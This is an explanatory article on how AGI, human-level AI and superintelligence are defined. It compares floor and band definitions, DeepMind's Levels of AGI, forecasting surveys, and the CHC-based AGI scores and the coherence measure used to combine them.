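# Definitions of AGI and Whether Human-Level Performance Is a Passing Point

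## What AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do most of the mental work people do, unlike a chess program, which only plays chess. Nearly every definition sets the bar by comparison with humans. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a research group that measures what AI systems can do, defines it in the usual way, as a system that would "match or exceed" humans on the great majority of mental tasks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek have all said they intend to build one. "Human-level AI" means much the same thing. Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* mentions that the policy researcher Helen Toner has suggested replacing "AGI" with this term, which Todd likes because it shows both where the bar is and how vague it is. "Superintelligence", or ASI for artificial superintelligence, means AI that greatly exceeds people in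 virtually everything.

Whether AI will stay near human level for long or go straight past it depends partly on facts about machines and partly on how the speaker defines human level.

### Where the words came from

The idea of a machine cleverer than any person had a name decades before the term AGI appeared. The statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". It would have to far outperform the best mathematician at mathematics and the best negotiator at negotiating. Because designing machines is also an intellectual activity, it could design better machines. The paper opens with Good's claim that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

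The phrase "artificial general intelligence" appeared in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud worried about an arms race. Self-replicating factories might let a country multiply its arsenal within days, and software able to replace people would remove another restraint, since people get tired, make mistakes and sometimes resist fighting senseless wars. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that are usable wherever industry or the military would otherwise need a human intelligence. Such systems did not have to be conscious or work like a brain, as long as they could replace a person at tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane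 or planning a battle.

Gubrud, the earliest known user of the term "artificial general intelligence", doubted that a machine would be simply equal to a person. A computer that reasons as well as a person also works without breaks, has direct access to fast processors and databases, and can be copied without twenty years of schooling. "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability," he wrote. He thought it more likely that AI would evolve through odd, only roughly humanlike forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

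Hardly anyone in AI noticed the paper. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes how the phrase was proposed again. In "2002 or so", he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would annoy people, so he emailed friends to ask for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love the term but adopted it, and he learned of Gubrud's earlier use only some years later.

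The obvious alternative to "AGI" was "strong AI", the term the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using. Goertzel objected that it implied everyone else's work was "weak AI", which seemed disrespectful to people who had built a chess champion. He also objected that philosophers, following John Searle, already used the term for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. He had doubts about "general" as well, because no real system is good at everything. Much of the current disagreement about AGI is over how general a system has to be.

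The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) applies the word to any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom's "virtually all" is slightly less demanding than Good's "all", and he puts no number on "greatly". The forecasting group AI Futures does, according to Todd. It requires the gap between the machine and the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, which presupposes a scale for measuring such gaps. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg, sets a much higher bar. Its superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it finishes perhaps ten times sooner.

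Some writers use "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US Marine Corps University, introduces "superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence" as an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in all relevant domains. Todd uses "AGI" for a very different kind of machine.

### Floors and bands

Some definitions of AGI are floor definitions, meaning they set a minimum but no maximum. Todd quotes one from Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. Hinton defines AGI as AI that is "at least as good as humans" at nearly all the cognitive things humans do. A system that meets this bar still meets it no matter how much it improves, so every superintelligence is also an AGI by Hinton's definition.

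A band definition sets a maximum as well as a minimum, so a system can leave the category by getting better. Genewein and colleagues use AGI this way, to mean a system "roughly as intelligent as a single human", or more concretely, one that performs at the median human's level on most cognitive tasks. A system that performed at expert level on all cognitive tasks would fall between their AGI and their ASI.

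Few definitions use bands. The table below compares Hinton's wording and theirs with four others, including those in OpenAI's 2018 Charter and Wiktionary's entry for *artificial general intelligence*.

| Whose definition | Key words | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, in *Nanotechnology and International Security* | "rival or surpass the human brain" | Floor |
| OpenAI's Charter | "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Floor |
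| Hinton, quoted by Todd | "at least as good as humans" | Floor |
| Wiktionary | "matches or exceeds" human intelligence | Floor |
| METR, on common usage | "match or exceed human-level capabilities" | Floor |
| Genewein and colleagues | "roughly as intelligent as a single human" | Band |

A few definitions don't make clear whether human-level ability is a minimum. Google DeepMind defines AGI as a system with the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship and writes about using AI, asks in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* for an AI "as good as most human experts" at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. In practice these are probably minimums too, because it would be strange to withdraw either label from a system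 that had become too good. Other definitions leave out human ability. METR mentions one that requires world economic growth of 10%, and the related idea of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks from the start, because current models are already superhuman in many respects. "Roughly as intelligent as a single human" therefore has to describe some kind of overall level rather than each separate ability. For that level, they borrow from a formal measure by Legg and Marcus Hutter, which scores an agent by its average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. Nobody can run that test on a real system, and they don't use it literally. They use it to argue that intelligence is a continuum, and that AGI and ASI therefore don't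 need exact boundaries as long as the distance between them is large.

If a definition sets a floor of human level on nearly every task, a system qualifies only when its weakest required ability reaches that level. By then, its stronger abilities may be far above human level. The first system to satisfy Hinton's wording could therefore be far from what a person would recognise as an equal, which is close to what Gubrud predicted.

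Under a floor definition, a system remains AGI however much it improves, so the claim that AGI will be a brief stage is false unless it refers to something else, most likely the time between the first AGI and the first superintelligence. The length of that interval depends on where the two minimums are set. Genewein and colleagues set the minimum for AGI at the median person and the minimum for superintelligence above whole research fields. METR gives the common definition of AGI but adopts a stricter one for its own briefing: AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including complex projects that last months. A forecaster who measures from METR's minimum will get a shorter interval than one who measures from the median person, even with the same machines and the same threshold for superintelligence. The two can therefore seem to disagree about the speed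 of AI when they differ only in where they start measuring.

### Two claims in "human level is transient"

The phrase "human level is transient" can mean that AI systems will pass through the human level quickly, or that human level will stop being a useful yardstick. Either claim can be true without the other, but people easily confuse them and often treat arguments for the first as if they also established the second.

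Even if AI passes human level quickly, human level may remain a useful reference point, just as engineers give a jet's speed in multiples of the speed of sound although an accelerating jet may spend only seconds near it. That depends on what people want to use it for. Todd gives one reason for drawing the line at human level: an AI with narrower abilities than a person remains a tool that makes people more productive, whereas one that can do almost everything a person can would be more like an addition to the workforce, or even a new species. Gubrud's test of replacement marks much the same change. If the purpose is to mark that change, the date on which AI reaches human level matters a great deal, even if AI is far beyond it a month later.

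Even if AI progress became very slow, making the speed claim false, human level could still be a poor measure, because an AI's abilities may be too uneven for one level to describe. In early 2026 Todd judged the models of the time superhuman at recalling information, expert at coding tasks of several hours, and worse than nearly anyone at running a project that lasts longer than two days or so, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. Those gaps have since changed, but even if a system with a similar profile stayed the same for thirty years, an employer would learn very little from the label "human-level" about which tasks to give it.

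The tests people use to judge machine intelligence also change, as Deni Ellis Béchard describes in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. Chess was treated as a sign of thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, after which it counted for less. In 2025, GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by text alone, but the result barely made the news. Béchard cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who thinks people redefine "real intelligence" to keep something for themselves. A more charitable explanation is that people had assumed anything able to play grandmaster chess could do much else, and were right to drop chess as a sign of general intelligence once Deep Blue showed otherwise. Which explanation fits has to be decided separately for each test.

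Tools cause a separate problem. Genewein and colleagues point out that the human level rises with technology, because a person with a textbook and a computer can do more than a person without them. In the extreme case, humans could reach any level by first building a superintelligence and then asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues rule this out by stipulating that the experts in their comparison have only the technology and culture of 2010. A definition can hold the human level constant by specifying which people it means, which tools they have, and the date. Most published definitions of AGI specify none of this, which I think is a fault in the definitions more than in the idea of comparing machines with people.

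The claim that AI will not stop at human level is often mistaken for the stronger claim that it will pass through that level quickly. Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI would plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if collectives of AI systems working together are counted. But they leave open whether the changes beyond AGI would take months or decades. Someone who accepts the first claim still needs a further argument for the second.

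### The dispute in late 2026

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI that he personally thought "we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither specified a definition or a test. Legg called such declarations premature, CNA reported, though by late November he had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. After trying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Mollick concluded that AGI had "almost" arrived. In One Useful Thing he describes a research paper that the model produced with less than an hour of his time. He found it better on a first read than he would expect from second-year PhD students, but unpublishable at 182 pages, because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and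 never cut anything. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had worked out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof had passed a series of independent technical checks by 27 November, Inc. Russia reported, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not yet recognised it. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, but El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) points out that he did not identify the model he meant. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself everywhere, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours of practice, in a post reproduced in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026).

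## Which people and what score: levels of AGI

When LeCun answered Musk with the example of teenage drivers, the two were comparing AI with very different people. Most teenagers can learn to drive, but hardly any mathematician in history could have made progress on the Riemann hypothesis. "Human level" can refer to either group, so anyone who uses it as a threshold has to say which people the machine is compared with (the reference group), how well it must do against them, and on how many tasks.

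Changing only the reference group can greatly change a program's score. Suppose one adult in fifty can read Polish, and a translation program does better than only a quarter of those readers. The program is at a poor 25th percentile among Polish readers but at the 98.5th among all adults, because it also beats the 98% who can't read Polish.

### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023, *Position*) is the best-known attempt to set an explicit threshold for AGI. The paper grades AI systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it does that well, and has only two categories, narrow and general. Performance has five levels, above a Level 0 for non-AI tools such as calculators.

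| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Gemini (2023) |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
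| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

The percentiles count only adults who have the skill in question. A system's English writing, for example, is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. To earn a general rating, a system has to reach the minimum on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some.

Each level is a minimum, but a system stops being "Competent" once it qualifies as "Expert", so each name covers a range of performance. The median skilled adult sits at the second of five levels, and the scale extends past the best human. Morris and colleagues call the top level for general systems artificial superintelligence rather than AGI. Their threshold for superintelligence is lower than Bostrom's, because a system could reach it by beating the best person at most tasks by a small margin, while Bostrom requires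 a large one. They also expect such a system to do some things no human can, such as communicating with animals, which can't be scored against a percentile of humans.

A Competent AGI would already have a wider range of skills than any one person. "Levels of AGI" ranks performance one task at a time, so the system would translate like a median translator, keep accounts like a median accountant and write code like a median programmer. The AGI that Genewein and colleagues describe could be a good deal weaker, because they compare it with the median human, who can't translate Polish. Shane Legg is an author of both papers.

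### The six principles

Morris and colleagues built the scale after comparing nine earlier definitions, from which they drew six principles. They want AGI defined by what a system can do, regardless of how it works inside. This rules out requiring consciousness, for which no agreed test exists, or the brain's "complexity and speed", which Gubrud included in his 1997 definition.

Morris and colleagues want a definition to require performance as well as generality. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the chatbots of the time were already AGI, because they could discuss almost any topic and attempt many kinds of tasks. Morris and colleagues reply that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, doesn't yet perform well enough for its range of abilities to qualify it as AGI.

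"Levels of AGI" does not require physical tasks, though it counts a robot body as making a system more general. The AI researcher Gary Marcus's proposal that an AGI should be able to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen is therefore too strict by its definition. The paper does require metacognitive abilities, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. LeCun's example is hard to place on this scale because driving is partly physical, so a failure to drive might not matter, but a failure to learn a new skill in 20 hours would matter a great deal. The paper also prefers tasks that people value in real life, which it calls ecological validity, even if those tasks are harder to grade automatically than the usual AI tests.

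Another principle is that a system should be judged by what it could do, even if the law or public opinion keeps it from being used. Morris and colleagues think OpenAI's Charter is weak on this point, because its reference to economically valuable work seems to imply that a system must be deployed before it counts. They put autonomy on a separate scale, from AI as a tool to AI as an independent agent, because the owner of a very capable system may choose to use it only as a consultant. The Charter instead includes "highly autonomous" in its definition.

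The remaining principle is to define a path with several stages, like the standard levels of driving automation. Morris and colleagues can then place rival definitions on one scale. They classify Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's AGI as Emerging, Legg's own older definition (a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can) as Competent, and OpenAI's as Exceptional.

That last placement is debatable. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans" and gives no percentile. If "humans" means typical workers, Competent would fit about as well as Exceptional, which is two levels higher.

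The levels also separate risks that a single threshold would group together. Morris and colleagues associate Expert AGI with job losses across many industries, and expect most concerns about human extinction to arise at the two levels above it. They think some risks shrink at higher levels because a more capable system makes fewer simple mistakes.

### What "most tasks" leaves open

The scale can't yet be used to grade a real system with any precision, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge. They don't list the tasks, and they don't say what share of them a system must master or whether it can fail at learning new skills and still qualify. They expect the required share to be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too, and they decline to endorse a figure such as 90%.

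These gaps can determine the result. For example, an invented system beats an untrained person on all 100 cognitive tasks in an invented benchmark. The table shows the number of tasks on which it reaches each percentile.

| Compared with | 50th percentile or higher | 90th percentile or higher | 99th percentile or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who have the skill | 70 tasks | 40 tasks | 15 tasks |
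| All adults | 95 tasks | 75 tasks | 45 tasks |

If "most tasks" means more than half, the system is Competent by the standard of skilled adults, because it reaches their median on 70 tasks but their 90th percentile on only 40. If "most tasks" means at least 90%, 70 tasks aren't enough and the system is only Emerging. If the comparison is with all adults and "most tasks" means more than half, the system is Expert, because it reaches their 90th percentile on 75 tasks. People may therefore agree on every score and still disagree about whether the system is Emerging or Expert.

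The share of tasks a system must pass determines which of its abilities set its level. Under a 90% rule, it may fall short on only 10% of tasks, so its level depends on tasks it does fairly badly, whereas under a simple majority rule it depends on tasks the system does moderately well. If an AI's abilities are uneven, the two rules can give it very different levels.

Even the paper doesn't use one reference group consistently. It rates the image generator Dall-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. Under the paper's own rule, Dall-E 2 should be compared with people who can draw, and the rating would be much harder to defend if those people were professional illustrators.

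Morris and colleagues suggest a "living" benchmark that testers keep adding tasks to. They point out that it is easier to show that a system is not AGI at some level than to show that it is, since a tester only has to find things people can typically do and the system can't. But if a system can fail some share of the tasks and still qualify, a few such failures don't show that it isn't AGI, and people still have to decide how large that share can be.

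Percentiles also rank people without measuring the distances between them. Suppose a million people practise a skill and their ability follows a bell curve. The 90th percentile is then about 1.3 standard deviations above the median, the 99th is about 1.0 above that, and the best of the million would typically be another 2.5 above the 99th. The step from Exceptional to Superhuman would then be longer than the two steps from Competent to Exceptional combined. A system that improved at a constant rate would spend much longer at some levels than at others, which the level numbers don't show.

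### Where current models stand

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 as Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and tasks that required factual accuracy. They therefore rated the systems Emerging AGI overall. A later revision of the paper renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" and kept the 2023 example systems. METR repeats the Emerging AGI rating in its briefing, describing ChatGPT and Gemini as below the median skilled human in most domains.

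The rating was reasonable for the chatbots of 2023, but one of the main reasons for it was their weakness at mathematics, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Moving a current model up to Competent would still require an agreed list of tasks, which doesn't exist.

Some verdicts from 2026 can be roughly mapped to these levels. If the "human experts" in Mollick's standard for AGI are the paper's skilled adults, his standard is close to Competent, and his "almost" would put Claude Fable 5.2 just below that level. In early October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers using a similar reference group. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it wasn't originally trained for, at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% of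 the researchers said that such a system already exists. The sample is small, and "a wide range" is easier to satisfy than "most".

### What the choice does to forecasts

Forecasters who give different years for AGI have often answered different questions. The forecasting platform Metaculus asks separately when the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one will appear. In late October 2026, the median answer was 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system and 8 November 2030 for the general one.

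The weakly general system has to pass four tests, all of which a typical college-educated person should find easy. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* lists them:

- a Turing test of the standard required for the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award;
- a score of at least 90% on Winograd questions, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to;
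- a mark at the 75th percentile of that year's students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam;
- learning to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play.

As its title suggests, this older version of the question called a system that met the same criteria an "artificial general intelligence", without the qualifier "weakly".

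For the general system, the tests only have to be "completable by at least some humans", a very different reference group. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold, lists the tests. The system must survive a two-hour Turing test in which the judges are trying to expose it, and assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions. It must also average 90% on exam questions from many fields of expertise, and solve 90% of a set of programming problems at the level of a job interview. The person who can build the Ferrari might not be the person who can pass the exams. The two Metaculus medians were taken at the same time, with 1,800 to 1,900 forecasters on each question, so the difference in tests probably explains most of the three-year gap between them. The Ferrari test may account for much of the gap, since robots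 have lagged behind software.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a far later median from a survey conducted in April and May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost no more than five times as much as the human. The percentile corresponds to Morris and colleagues' Expert level, but the institute also specifies the share of tasks, which they left open, and fixes the human standard at 2025 performance. Because the system must succeed in every such occupation, the date depends on the occupation where AI takes longest to meet the standard.

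The median expert gave 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record at forecasting) gave 2047. The 2050 figure assumes that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median estimate of the chance of that was 80%. Combining the experts' numbers gives a 40% chance by 2050, rising to 50% only in the late 2050s, so "experts expect AGI in 2050" is too simple a summary. A footnote on the same page defines AGI differently, as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is Superhuman on the DeepMind scale, two levels above the 90th percentile in the main text.

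The Cybernews survey used looser wording, and its median respondent expected AGI in three to five years or less. Experts answered both surveys in 2026, and the medians are about twenty years apart.

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, uses the term "high-level machine intelligence" instead of AGI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, defines this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The median forecast in the 2023 survey was 2047. In the latest survey, which 1,580 researchers answered in December 2024, it was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

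| Question | Compared with | Tasks | Latest median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | A typical college-educated person | Four named tests | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, general AI | At least some humans | Four named tests, one of them physical | November 2030 |
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | Human workers, no percentile given | Every task | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | 90th percentile professional of 2025 | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |
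| AI Impacts, full automation of labor | Human workers, no percentile given | Every occupation | 2098 |

A stricter definition can come with an earlier forecast. High-level machine intelligence must cover every task, including physical ones, and cost less than human workers. Both requirements are more demanding than those in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, yet the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence is earlier. Part of the reason may be that AI Impacts asks only about feasibility, while the institute's definition requires a commercial product and agreement among its panel. AI Impacts also surveys researchers who have published at leading AI venues, while the institute's panel includes economists and policy researchers.

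The last row of the table is the hardest to explain. AI Impacts asks some of its respondents when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the answer should be close to the one for every task. In 2023 it was 2116, 69 years after the date for tasks. In the latest survey it was 2098, still 56 years after. Grace and colleagues write that they don't know the cause. They mention that people who got the occupations question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Respondents might well give a later date after thinking about a job that is especially hard to automate.

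In the same survey, people gave later dates when given a year and asked for a probability than when given a probability and asked for a year. For high-level machine intelligence, the date for a 50% chance was 34 years away with the first method and 17 with the second. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. Uneven reporting adds to the problem. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found evidence that the date for tasks has been reported far more widely than the date for occupations, and it proposes a single estimate combining the two.

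Some of the movement in these forecasts reflects changing expectations about the speed of progress. In June 2026 the Metaculus medians were June 2028 for the weakly general system and February 2033 for the general one. By late October the first had moved about ten months closer and the second more than two years, although the questions had the same titles. A change in the answers to one question is much better evidence about expected progress than a difference between two surveys that define AGI differently.

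## Which abilities and how to combine them: the human ability profile

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists the tasks that an AGI would have to master, which Morris and colleagues never did. Most of the list comes from tests that psychologists give to people. The paper defines an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at using them. It scores systems from 0% to 100%, and 100% means AGI.

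Hendrycks and colleagues compare the system with what well-educated adults commonly know and can do, not with their combined expertise. A system could therefore score 100% without being able to do an accountant's job, which a Competent AGI on the DeepMind scale could probably do. They also leave out physical skills and economic value. They point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

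### The theory of human abilities

The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which draws on more than a century of test results. Psychologists give the same people many different tests, then use a statistical method called factor analysis to find which scores rise and fall together. Suppose people who do well on one vocabulary test usually do well on another, but their vocabulary scores poorly predict how well they can rotate shapes in their heads. The two vocabulary tests then probably depend on a common ability, and shape rotation on a different one.

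The theory arranges abilities in three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as associative memory, which links a face to a name. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as working memory and processing speed, and the top layer is general intelligence. The broad abilities are related but can diverge. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems generally peaks and declines earlier in life than accumulated knowledge does. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, almost all the major individually administered intelligence tests followed the theory by the 2000s.

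### The tests and the scores

Hendrycks and colleagues turn the broad abilities into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score. The table shows how many of those 10 percentage points GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) earned in each domain.

| Domain | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters, comprehension, essays, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
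| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning, working out what others know | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding text, sounds and images in mind and changing them | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning something and recalling it days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, and not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
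| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, calculating and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%.

Some of the tests are ordinary human ones. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the system has to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback, then find a new rule when the old one stops working. It passes if it makes fewer than 15 errors. Hendrycks and colleagues also wrote two private sets of Raven's Progressive Matrices, which are puzzles about finding the missing piece of a pattern. The system is tested once with the puzzles as pictures and once with them described in words. Each time, it gets one point if it beats half the human population and two if it reaches the 90th percentile, for a maximum of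 four points.

Other tests needed more adapting. A language model can reread anything still in its input, so it could pass a memory test without having stored anything. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore start a new session before asking the questions and turn off tools such as internet search. In one test, the system reads a 3,000-word story, goes through 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then answers questions about the plot. In the speed tests, time the system spends "thinking" before it answers counts against it.

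The pass marks are set at different levels of human ability. For speed, the standard is the average well-educated adult. For science, it is the top mark in Advanced Placement exams, which American students take at school for university credit. That mark is often around the 80th percentile of those who sit the exams. Full marks on Raven's puzzles require a score at the 90th percentile. A typical graduate would therefore score below 100%, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested.

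GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points in just three domains: knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. The largest gap was in long-term memory storage. Neither model could retain much from one session to the next, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia. GPT-5 also scored 0 out of 4 for avoiding invented facts and 0 out of 2 for visual reasoning.

These scores describe the models of 2025 and are a poor guide to those of late 2026. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the framework still listed no model newer than GPT-5. Todd guessed early in the year that GPT-5.4 would do better, especially on memory, if it ran inside software that let it work as an agent, but he doubted that it would reach 100% in every domain. Models still invented facts in the spring. In April, GPT-5.5 achieved the highest accuracy yet on a test of factual knowledge by Artificial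 Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, but it did worse than the best of its rivals on hallucination. Hendrycks and colleagues had written in October 2025 that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. Without new scores, it is hard to say how close the best models came.

### Why the average can mislead

Because the total is an average, a system can score 90% and still have no long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example, say that the total "could be misleading", and recommend publishing the whole profile with it.

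*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes a different way to combine the domains. An average works fairly well for people, because those who are good at one broad ability tend to be good at the others, and few lack one entirely. But an AI model can reach human level in mathematics and score zero in memory. Fourati objects that an average lets the mathematics score make up for the memory score, even though a person with no working memory would also reason badly.

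The alternative starts from the generalised mean. If *n* is the number of domains and *s_i* is the score in domain *i*, as a fraction between 0 and 1, then

M_p = ((1/n) Σ s_i^p)^(1/p)

The exponent *p* sets how much a strong domain can make up for a weak one. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, for which one multiplies all *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. When *p* is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which depends heavily on the lowest scores. If *p* fell without limit, the result would simply be the score in the weakest domain. Fourati thinks that would be too strict to measure progress, because it would ignore every improvement anywhere else. Since no single value of *p* is obviously right, the coherence-based measure takes the average of M_p over all values from −1 to 1:

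Coherence score = (1/2) ∫ M_p dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

Two invented systems with four domains each show the effect.

| | Domain scores | Ordinary average (p = 1) | Geometric mean (p = 0) | Harmonic mean (p = −1) | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even system | 60%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Uneven system | 100%, 100%, 38%, 2% | 60% | 30% | 7% | 31% |

The harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average of the scores' reciprocals. The uneven system's reciprocals are 1, 1, 2.6 and 50, which average about 13.7, so its harmonic mean is 7%. Almost all of the 13.7 comes from the domain at 2%, so further gains in the other three would hardly raise the harmonic mean.

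Fourati applied the measure to the earlier set of scores. GPT-5's ordinary average was 58%, its geometric mean was 16%, and its harmonic mean was close to zero. Its coherence score was 24%, compared with 7% for GPT-4.

The 24% depends heavily on how Fourati handles zero scores. The geometric and harmonic means drop to zero if any domain is at zero, so he replaces every zero with one millionth, which he describes as the lowest detectable ability. With GPT-5's current domain scores, the formula then gives 23%, but it gives 36% if zeros are replaced with one hundredth. The test results don't favour either value, because a zero in this framework means only that the system earned no points. A system that remembered a little, but never enough to pass, would also get zero.

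For the same reason, one improvement can change the coherence score a lot. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on long-term memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its ordinary average would be three points higher, while its coherence score, again with the current domain scores, would rise from 23% to about 54%. The first usable memory probably should count for more than three points, but much of the jump in the coherence score comes from the choice of one millionth.

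Fourati supports the measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% is close to the 18% its Pro version scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and that GPT-4's 7% is close to the 6% it scored on a set of hard reasoning questions. This is weak evidence, because the share of puzzles a model solves depends on how hard they are, and scores on an easier set would have matched the ordinary average just as well.

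The choice of mean doesn't affect whether a system counts as AGI. No domain can score above 100%, so the average reaches 100% only when every domain does, and then all the other means are 100% too. The dispute is about how far a system that scores below 100% is from AGI.

### Where the scale ends

The cap on each domain prevents superhuman ability in one from making up for a lack of ability in another. Without it, a system at 200% in mathematics and 0% in memory would average 100% across the two.

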